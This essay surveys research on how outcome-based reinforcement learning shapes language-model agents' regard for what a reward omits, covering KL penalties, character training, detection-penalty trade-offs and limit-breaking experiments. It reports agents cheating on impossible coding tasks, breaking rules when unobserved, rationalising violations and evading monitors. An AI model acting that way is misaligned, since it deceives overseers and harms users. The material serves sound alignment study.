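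In many cases, carelessness neither helps nor hurts the agent's score. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how training can still magnify whatever difference there was between careful and careless behaviour beforehand. In Geodesic's model, an action gains from an update in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so when two actions have the same advantage, the more common one gains more. Suppose an agent fails 70% of the time, succeeds carefully 20% of the time and succeeds carelessly 10% of the time. By the time this kind of training has reduced failures to 1%, the agent succeeds carefully about 92% of the time and carelessly about 7%. The ratio of careful to careless successes has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, though both earned the same reward. If the careless method had started out twice as common as the careful one,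 it would have ended up ahead by the same ratio.

The same thing can happen to motives. Geodesic considers two patterns of thought that produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, and finds that the one that is more common at the start again tends to become dominant. Geodesic's model is far simpler than a real network, and Geodesic warns that it does not prove that language models behave the same way. If they do, much of what happens to the values that a reward omits will depend on how the language model behaved before reinforcement learning.

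## The view that language models already know and respect what the reward omits

If training magnifies the habits a model already has, side effects may look quite different for a language model than for a robot that starts with random movements. Before it receives any outcome reward, a language model has learned from a huge amount of writing by and about people, and its developers have usually trained it to be considerate. The hopeful view is that the model therefore knows what people mind and is somewhat inclined to act on that knowledge, and that reinforcement learning doesn't change it enough to remove that inclination.

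### Knowing a value and giving it weight

The designer of the box-moving robot wanted it to respect common-sense limits but couldn't write them as a formula. A language model doesn't need such a formula, and if asked what might go wrong as the robot crosses the room, it will probably mention the vase. Predicting text well requires this sort of knowledge, because people often write about what annoys and injures them.

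Pretraining gives a language model knowledge of what the reward omits, but it doesn't determine how much that knowledge affects what the model does. People also write about vandals and careless contractors, so the model learns to predict what a vandal would say as well as what a considerate person would say.

Suppose an agent deletes someone's files whenever the gain to its task, 0.1, exceeds $w$ times the hours of work it expects the owner to lose. The true loss is 5 hours. An agent with $w = 0.03$ that wrongly expects a loss of 1 hour deletes the files, because 0.1 exceeds 0.03. With the correct estimate, the product would be 0.15 and the agent would leave the files alone. An agent with $w = 0.01$ deletes the files even with the correct estimate, because the product is only 0.05. A neural network needn't contain any such formula, but it can still underestimate a harm or give it too little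 weight, and only the first failure goes away as models learn more.

Developers try to supply the weight through character training, which teaches a model to act consistently on a set of values, often written in a document called a constitution. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, describe one account of why this might work. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and later training brings out one of them, a helpful assistant. Training that changes this character's traits can then affect behaviour in situations the training never covered. If this is right, developers needn't list vases, sockets and walls, because a model that plays a considerate character will look out for all of them.

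### Whether values or capabilities come first

The theorem on omitted attributes assumes that an agent can trade any attribute for any other. In practice, many things people value rise and fall together, at least in situations an ordinary agent can bring about. If an agent can only choose delivery routes, for example, shorter trips usually also save fuel and the drivers' time, so rewarding speed alone does little harm. An agent that can also rewrite the drivers' contracts could increase speed in ways that harm the drivers.

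Some alignment researchers therefore see a race between learning human values and gaining other capabilities. More capable agents are better able to achieve some of the things people value without the others, so a proxy has to match human values more closely to be safe. But more capable models may also learn those values more accurately. Whether the outcome is good depends on whether models learn values fast enough to stay within the shrinking margin of error, and this argument doesn't establish whether they will.

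Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deceptive alignment, the strategy of a schemer, is very unlikely if the model understands its developers' goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed. Language models do seem to learn in this order, since they could explain what a user wanted well before they could carry out a long project. Wheaton also considers long-term goals very unlikely to appear during pretraining. This is less convincing, because pretraining text is full of people who make long-term plans and deceive their employers, so a model need not discover long-term planning or deception from scratch. Understanding a goal early makes it easier for training to strengthen that goal, but doesn't guarantee that training will do so.

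*Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how models' values change after pretraining, found that later preference training rarely changes the values set by an earlier stage. This gives some support to the common practice of teaching a model to be considerate before training it heavily on outcomes. But preference training and outcome training reward different things, so a late stage that strongly rewards carelessness might still undo the earlier values.

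### The pull of the starting model

Developers can deliberately hold a model near its starting point with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that response. Training then looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add the term $\mu\,(1 - \sum_y \pi(y))$, where $\mu$ is a constant to be found. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0$.
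2. Rearranging gives $\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + c$, where $c$ is the same for every response.
3. Taking exponentials, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. If one option earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

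Suppose a coding agent starts with a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) of taking a careless option that earns 0.1 more reward than the careful one. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies those odds by about 2.7, which raises the chance to about 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it multiplies them by about 148, which raises the chance to about 60%.

| Starting chance of the careless option | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.005$ |
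|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The penalty works only while $\beta$ is large enough relative to the reward at stake. A careless option with starting probability $p$ reaches 50% when $\beta$ falls to $\Delta / \log\frac{1-p}{p}$. For the 1% option, this is about 0.022. Making the option 10,000 times rarer lowers the threshold only to about 0.007, so a good starting character gives only limited extra protection when the penalty is weak. A larger reward can also overcome a stronger penalty. If carelessness turns certain failure into success, $\Delta$ is 1, and even $\beta = 0.1$ lets the 1% option rise to 99.6%. An agent stuck halfway through a task because it lacks a password is in roughly this position.

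These figures describe the best policy under the penalty. Real training may never reach it, especially if the model never tries the rare option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also points out that a response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. But language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so this complete protection seldom applies.

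Moving away from the starting model isn't bad in itself. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that if the reward equals an answer's true acceptability, the optimal model for any $\beta$ gives answers that are, on average, at least as acceptable as the starting model's.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same formula to work out when a bad habit will grow. Its main example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The habit becomes more common if high-reward responses from the starting model show it more often than other responses. When optimisation is weak, the change is proportional to the gap in average reward between responses with the habit and those without it, and to $p(1-p)$, which also affected how fast the coding agent became careless. Sycophancy doesn't grow if the reward reliably favours accuracy.

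With stronger optimisation, the average reward is a poor guide to which scripts will become more common, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose careful scripts always earn 0.5, while half of careless scripts earn 1 and the other half earn 0. Both kinds average 0.5, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the share of careless scripts rises from 1% to about 43%, and nearly all of these earn 1. A developer who compared only average rewards would have missed this.

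### Where the penalty fails

A KL penalty measures how much the model's choice of words has changed, but not how much harm those words do. Deleting a stranger's folder instead of a temporary one may require only a different folder name. KL divergence is usually measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Raising the probability of one careless choice from 1% to 60% adds about 2.1 nats. Picking the highest-scoring of 21 answers produces about the same divergence, and people don't usually consider that a drastic change to a model.

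Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this point about small, well-targeted changes in a study that shaped how researchers think about the penalty. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against these smaller proxies. The true reward, as scored by the large model, first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed roughly

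$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. This peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. If the formula holds that far, a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point ends up no better than it started.

Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons, and it was no worse with larger language models. Adding a KL penalty did not increase the true reward at any given distance. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that use no reward model. It also reports that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of more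 preference data.

A policy can also stay very close to its starting point and still fail badly if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are exponentially rare, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but less so.

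Suppose errors have a heavy tail, with an error of size $t$ appearing once in $t^2$ answers. A model that learned to produce an error of 10,000 once in 10,000 answers would raise its average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. Producing an error of a million once in a million answers gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats. The proxy reward can therefore rise arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value. If the tail were light, with an error of size $t$ having probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat, however large the error.

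Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. A pass-or-fail reward can't have a heavy tail, because it never exceeds 1. Training on such a reward therefore avoids catastrophic Goodhart, but a careless option that raises the pass rate can still become dominant if $\beta$ is small.

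A stronger penalty would help, but it can prevent the model from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties of different strengths on a small language model and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions the model has already found. On one task, the model with a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.3$ solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 79.7% for rehearsal. On a mathematical task, the model with the same penalty solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal.

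Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used method for training reasoning models, omits it from the objective. The method limits how much the model changes in each update but not how far it moves in total. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that other large training runs have also succeeded without the penalty, and calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a faulty reward can do without repairing the reward. For models trained without it, any protection has to come from the starting model and from how reinforcement learning behaves without a penalty.

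### How far training moves a model on its own

Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained other copies on worked examples instead. At similar levels of success on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the others lost much more. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted these losses well for both methods.

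A model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from its own attempts, so training makes some of the things it already does more common. Training on worked examples, by contrast, can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever have given. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when many solutions would earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the starting model.

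This should favour careful habits when carelessness brings no advantage. Before training, the agent in the earlier example had two careful successes for every careless one. The always-successful policy closest to its starting policy keeps that ratio, so the agent is careful about 67% of the time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more extreme result in a theoretical model, where training without any penalty leaves only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. This agent would then always be careful. Geodesic's model gave a result between these two. All three results suggest that a model that starts out considerate would tend to stay that way, but only where careful and careless methods earn the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether models kept skills such as answering general-knowledge questions, but a model could keep all of these while becoming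 less careful with other people's files.

A model may change more when it has to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the language that models use in their written reasoning. When a reward depends only on the final answer, it isn't affected by whether anyone else can read the steps before that answer. They prove that training with such a reward puts no upper limit on how far the language can drift from ordinary human usage, whereas training on fixed examples does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though they don't show by how much.

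They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems and measured drift by how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. Two of the models could hardly solve the problems before training, and their reasoning became harder to follow than that of copies trained on examples. The third, Qwen, could already solve many of them. Much of what it had to learn was to stop after answering, and its reasoning remained about as easy to follow as that of copies trained on examples.

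The pattern is a problem for the hopeful view because the starting model's habits seem to survive best on tasks it can nearly do already, while developers train their strongest models on tasks that no earlier model could do. The evidence is limited, since readable reasoning isn't the same as concern for side effects and these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Rewarding good character

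Developers can also include good behaviour in the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, wrote conversations to test fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. One conversation might call for introducing a risky firmware update in stages. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations, rewarded the traits, and compared the result with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

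The new model improved on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and helpfulness and got significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. A version whose extra data came only from health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the gains came from the reward rather than the subject matter.

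This is good evidence that a concern learned in one area can carry over to others, as the hopeful view requires. It also shows that the other 95% of training didn't erase that concern. Part of the change was greater caution, as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

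The traits also seemed to resist later training. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, which often makes a model behave worse in unrelated areas. Scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the one trained on beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from that of extensive reinforcement learning in general.

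### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

A harder test is to reward a model for doing what its character training forbids. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution of five rules, including ones against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They first trained the model on invented documents about the rules, then on examples of following them, and finally by reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. The trained model gave harmful answers less often than the original and kept nearly all its abilities.

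They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests, but only when these were rewritten as math problems. Without character training, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests at first and 82% after 60 training steps. With character training, the share reached 60% after 60 steps, and after 120 it was about the same as without. Continuing to reward the model for following its constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but the share still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

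The character-trained models still knew their rules, but the rules had largely stopped affecting what they did. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned in writing that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the model without character training, which often gave no justification at all. Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring the rate of harmful answers back near its original level. The written reasoning could still warn developers, since a monitor could read it.

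Rewarding the models for cheating on programming tasks had a similar effect. On one set of impossible coding problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. Mixing in questions about the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. On another set, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the model without character training.

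Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or none, and found little difference in the results. This is evidence against the hope that a model will keep following a rule because it understands the reason for it. But one of the constitutions derived its rules from American interests, so the comparison may not be a fair test of whether better reasons help. Other studies they review found that the effects of character training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest this may be because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

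The training in these experiments was deliberately extreme. Half the prompts in the first experiment used the mathematical disguise, and every programming environment in the second allowed cheating. The experiments also used only one model, of modest size, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Ordinary outcome training rewards carelessness much less consistently, so we can't infer from these results how quickly it would weaken a model's concern for other people. The results do show that a model can still know a rule, and mention it in its reasoning, after training has removed most of the rule's influence on its behavior.

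## The view that training agents on outcomes brings the classical problem back

Khursheed and colleagues weakened a model's rules by deliberately rewarding it for breaking them. In 2026 several researchers argued that ordinary training on long tasks can do the same without anyone intending it. They reason that if an agent earns reward for finishing a task and loses reward only when somebody notices the harm it did along the way, training favours harm that helps with the task and goes unnoticed. They don't assume that language models start out indifferent to other people, or that reward becomes their goal.

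### How the old conditions return

The classical argument needs a reward that omits something, an agent with many means, and strong pressure towards the rewarded result. A chatbot trained on human ratings doesn't fit this description well, because the rater sees the whole answer and can mark it down for any fault. An agent that works for hours with a command line fits it better, for five reasons:

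1. Training scores task success in every episode.
2. Harm lowers the reward only if a person or a monitoring program notices it. Nobody reads every step of every long episode, and monitors miss things.
3. Long tasks offer many means. If 2% of steps present a chance to get ahead by breaking a rule, an agent meets such a chance in 2% of one-step tasks but in about 64% of fifty-step tasks.
4. Some tasks can't be solved as intended, for example because a test contains a mistake. On these, only a violation earns the reward.
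5. Training reinforces persistence. Agents that give up early fail many tasks they could have completed, so developers train them to keep trying, and an agent that keeps trying after the permitted methods run out is more likely to turn to others.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal pressure" to mean how strongly training rewards finishing a task compared with stopping or handing the decision back. GRPO can create this pressure even if nobody intends to reward stubbornness. Suppose eight attempts at an impossible task all end in an honest report of failure and earn 0. Because the scores are equal, the update doesn't reinforce honest reporting. If one of the eight instead breaks a rule unnoticed and earns 1, its advantage is about +2.6, and each honest report gets about −0.4. Unless honest reports earn something or violations can score below 0,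 training on such tasks can only make honest reporting less likely.

Persistence also seems to matter when it comes from instructions rather than training. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a prompt urging persistence raised the violation rate of open-weight models from 39% to 69%.

### When breaking a rule pays

Let $g$ be the extra reward an agent gains from a violation, $d$ the probability that someone notices it, and $F$ the penalty if they do. The violation raises the agent's expected reward when

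$$g > dF.$$

Suppose an agent that follows the rules finishes only part of a task and gets a reward of 0.7, while one that breaks a rule finishes everything and gets 1. If the penalty is 1 and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.2. That is less than the 0.3 gained, so breaking the rule increases the expected reward by 0.1. The careless coding agent gained the same advantage by deleting files without checking.

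The inequality comes from the economics of crime, where Gary Becker used it in 1968. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies it to AI agents. A court can't fine people more than they own, but a developer can set any penalty, and can also reduce the gain from a violation by giving the agent credit for stopping. In the example, either a penalty above 1.5 or a detection rate above 30% would make the violation unprofitable.

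The gain $g$ is much larger on an impossible task, where it is 1 because an agent that follows the rules gets a reward of 0. The table gives the detection rate at which a violation stops increasing the agent's expected reward.

| Penalty $F$ | Partly solvable task, $g = 0.3$ | Impossible task, $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 20% |

A penalty of 1 only cancels the reward, so on an impossible task the agent has nothing to lose by trying.

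Agents often don't know whether a task is impossible. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a model of training based on natural selection. Suppose honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.8 after subtracting effort. A violation earns a reward of 1, minus 0.1, but has a 30% chance of losing that reward as a penalty, so it is worth 0.6 on average. If the agent thinks the task is impossible with probability $w$, honest work is worth $0.8(1-w)$, and a violation is worth more once $w$ exceeds 25%. The penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, but not on the doubtful ones. Hochberg also shows that penalties can favour less noticeable violations over obvious ones. When they do, a fall in the number of violations a monitor catches is poor evidence that the agent has stopped committing them.

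According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an episode, because penalising flagged episodes might teach models to hide what they do. This keeps the monitors informative, but it also sets $F$ to zero for any violation that nothing else penalises, so any gain from such a violation is enough for training to favour it.

### Rules as obstacles

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) asks why a model that seems to understand its safety instructions would act against them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Baum's answer depends on a difference between two ways of interpreting a rule.

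Suppose a company forbids its agent from emailing customers without approval. The agent could treat the rule as evidence that the company doesn't want customers disturbed, and so not phone them either. Or it could treat the rule as an obstacle that applies only to emails, and phone them instead. If phoning customers helps finish the task and the penalty covers only emails, the second interpretation earns more reward. The agent can also earn more by emailing without approval when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Baum concludes that reward optimisation can favour treating safety rules as obstacles whenever breaking them earns more, after penalties, than respecting them.

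This directly challenges the hopeful view, which relies on a model using its knowledge of what people object to to work out the purpose behind a rule. An agent that interprets a rule more broadly than the penalties enforce it gives up some of its options for no reward. Outcome training can therefore discourage the model from using this knowledge, even though it could still explain the rule's purpose if asked. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on realistic office work. Agents that broke a documented rule had nearly always opened its text first, and they most often cited the user's goal as the reason.

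Baum argues that reward can also favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. If an agent writes that a rule is only meant for normal cases, then breaks the rule and succeeds, GRPO reinforces both the excuse and the violation. An agent whose reasoning leads it to stop gets no reward. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models did more motivated reasoning as training progressed, and used it to justify behaviour that contradicted their constitutions.

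Separate alignment training may not be enough to correct this. An agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. More task training could also make violations more rewarding by making them harder to notice. If the detection rate falls from 40% to 20%, the expected penalty in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A violation that gains 0.3 then increases the agent's expected reward, even though the rule and the penalty for being caught are the same.

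### Rules as prices

In November 2026, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues made a related argument about selection. They write that a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. A speeding fine works this way, and a driver in enough of a hurry may decide to pay it. But an employee who knows a client's secret isn't supposed to weigh keeping it against the value of a deal. The rule is meant to exclude that gain from consideration, and subtracting a number from a score can't do that, because a large enough gain will outweigh the number even when detection is certain.

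They then compare two email agents that are negotiating a deal and have access to private messages. One never discloses them, while the other holds back only where someone would notice. The agents can find themselves in three situations:

- Where training would notice a disclosure, both agents keep the messages private and earn the same reward.
- Where training would miss it, the conditional agent can use the messages to rescue a stalled deal, and earns more.
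- Where nobody scores the episode, as in much of deployment, neither agent's behaviour affects training.

So the reward never favours the agent that always complies, and in some episodes it favours the one that doesn't. The essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* similarly argues that punishing an AI for lying looks the same in training as punishing it for getting caught.

This argument requires only that the agent want to finish its assigned task, not that it have a secret long-term plan, so it holds even if Turner is right that reward rarely becomes an agent's goal. But it does not cover everything developers do. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that training on worked examples, or on documents that explain the rules, doesn't penalise violations, so their claim about penalties doesn't apply to it. They also accept that a network might come to hold something like a firm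 constraint, but they argue that the reward doesn't select for one and that good behaviour under observation can't prove that one exists.

### Narrow metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames the choice of what to measure. He writes that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises imperfect numbers such as user approval, engagement, benchmark scores and task completion rates. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to the harm social media companies did by pursuing growth and a few narrow metrics. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

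Acemoglu also suspects that the damage spreads, because companies keep adjusting one large model's weights for coding, legal work and mathematics in turn, and each adjustment may distort how it handles the others. Nobody can see inside the models well enough to be sure. Narrow training plausibly has broad effects, since training on OpenAI's health conversations improved a model's behaviour on unrelated tests, but that result doesn't show that rewards for coding make a model worse elsewhere.

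Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that each work in one clearly defined domain. Better metrics help against reward hacking but not side effects. Confining an agent to one domain does more to limit side effects, because the agent has fewer things it can sacrifice for its goal. It helps less if the domain itself requires broad access, as legal work does when it involves clients' private files.

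### Changing the sums

The developer has partial control over every term in the inequality. If a faulty test rewards cheating, a developer can repair the test so that cheating earns nothing, whether or not anyone notices it. In Hochberg's model, this removes the incentive at every level of the agent's confidence. But it works only for faults that somebody has found, and only for gains that come from a fault in the task. If an agent deletes a stranger's files to make room for its own work, repairing the tests would not remove the benefit of the extra room.

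Developers can also reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In the example where a violation earned 0.6, a reward of 0.7 would make such a report the better option. However, the agent would then also report any task that it thought had more than a 12.5% chance of being impossible, including many it could have solved. Developers could raise that threshold to 25% by checking about 19% of the reports and giving no reward for those found to be false. Without any reward for reports, the agent would start to cheat at that same 25% chance.

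Under GRPO, heavier penalties may achieve very little, although they look like the simplest solution. Doubling the penalty in the first example does raise the expected penalty to 0.4, above the gain of 0.3. But suppose a group contains seven careful attempts that earn 0.7 and one violation. If the violation goes undetected, it earns 1 and its advantage is about +2.6. If it is detected, its advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, because a larger penalty increases the violation's distance from the group mean and the group's standard deviation in the same proportion. With 20% detection, the average advantage is about +1.6, so training makes the violation more common. Only a detection rate above 50% would reverse this.

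The size of the penalty matters more in groups that also contain failures or several violations, and it would also matter more with an algorithm that didn't rescale rewards. But *TAP* (2026), which trained agents on tasks where acting without checking could cause harm, found that even with penalties four or eight times larger, most episodes in risky settings ended in a violation and the agents rarely checked first.

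### From the best policy to a real training run

The inequality describes which behaviour earns more reward, but training may not find that behaviour. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommends predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, because larger models trained for longer search better. Bengio uses words like "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, without assuming any inner desire. His approach assumes that training gets close enough to the best policy for this shorthand to predict well.

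In their November paper, Baum and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions before others, "point both ways". A bias towards simplicity favours the agent that always complies, since it never has to work out whether anyone would notice, while the conditional agent benefits from a bias towards reusing existing abilities, because pretrained models can already often tell when someone is testing them. They add that inductive biases decide only between policies that fit the reward about equally well, and that under goal pressure the compliant agent fits it worse. In September, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) had called the matter unsettled in *Norms at a Price* and taken no side.

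How much worse depends on the tasks. Suppose 2% of training tasks are impossible to complete within the rules and monitors miss 80% of the violations on those. An agent that breaks rules only in the missed cases earns $0.02 \times 0.8 = 0.016$ more reward per task than one that never does. By the same arithmetic as for the careless coding agent, a habit with that advantage would need about 6,750 updates to grow from 1% to 50%, and twice as many if developers removed half the impossible tasks. Selection clearly favours the habit but can easily be too weak to matter within one training run, especially if the behaviour starts out very rare. Hochberg found in simulations that very rare behaviour sometimes failed to spread before training ended, even though it earned the most reward.

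There is also some evidence that real models haven't reached the predicted endpoint. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues had found during OpenAI's training run, but found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions. Five models cheated in 88% of episodes, but when the researchers added one sentence stating whether the tests or the instructions had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. That sentence should have made little difference if the models had learned to treat every instruction as an obstacle.

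## Does training on task reward make models disregard what the reward omits?

An agent that causes damage after training may have been just as likely to cause it before. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to test the same model before and after, or compare it with a copy that had similar training but no chance to earn more reward by causing harm. Several groups did this with language models in 2026. Earlier work used small agents that learned from reward alone.

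### Boats, traffic and epidemics

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. This is reward hacking, since the agent collected points instead of finishing the race. The boat also kept catching fire and crashing into other boats. Despite these side effects, it scored 20% higher than human players on average.

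In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how the problem changes as agents improve, using simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained networks of very different sizes on them, and scored the results with a separate true objective. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and for four of those five the decline was sudden. In one case, the reward was average speed, while the true objective included short journey times. Small networks let their cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Most of the cars were already on the highway, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

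These results also bear on how much weight a value needs in the reward. Two of the rewards left out a cost: the political cost of epidemic restrictions in one, and the financial cost of treatment in the other. Larger networks did worse under both. Four other rewards included every consideration but gave one too little weight. Larger networks did worse under only one of these four, although longer training did harm under another. Six cases are weak evidence, but they agree with the recommendation example, in which giving a value half its proper weight preserved most of it.

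### Tasks where breaking a limit pays

Those agents started as untrained networks with no information about what people object to. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) instead trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Let $T$ be all the runs that the software allows, $C$ the runs that stay within the instructions' limits, and $V(\tau)$ the task reward for a run $\tau$, measured from a fixed baseline. Every conflict task met two conditions.

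1. At least one run in $C$ completes the task with $V(\tau) \ge 0$, so the agent can do what it was asked to do without breaking a limit.
2. Some violation earns more than any permitted run:

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \in T \setminus C} V(\tau).$$

Shen confirmed both conditions for each task by carrying out example runs with the same tools that the agent had.

In one kind of task, the agent completes computing jobs, partly on its own machine and partly through requests to an outside service, and the instructions cap the number of requests. Exceeding the cap would get more jobs done, and the reward depends only on the jobs completed. An agent that exceeds it has ignored something that the user cares about and the reward omits, but it hasn't cheated at the task in the way the boat did, because the extra work is real.

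Shen trained one copy of the model on task reward alone, and another on task reward with 1 subtracted for any run that broke a limit. The table shows each model's results on 48 attempts under the cap, and on the same jobs with a higher cap.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the cap | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Attempts that broke it and earned more than any permitted run could | 12.5% | 71% | 0% |
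| Real work under the cap | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Real work with the higher cap | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

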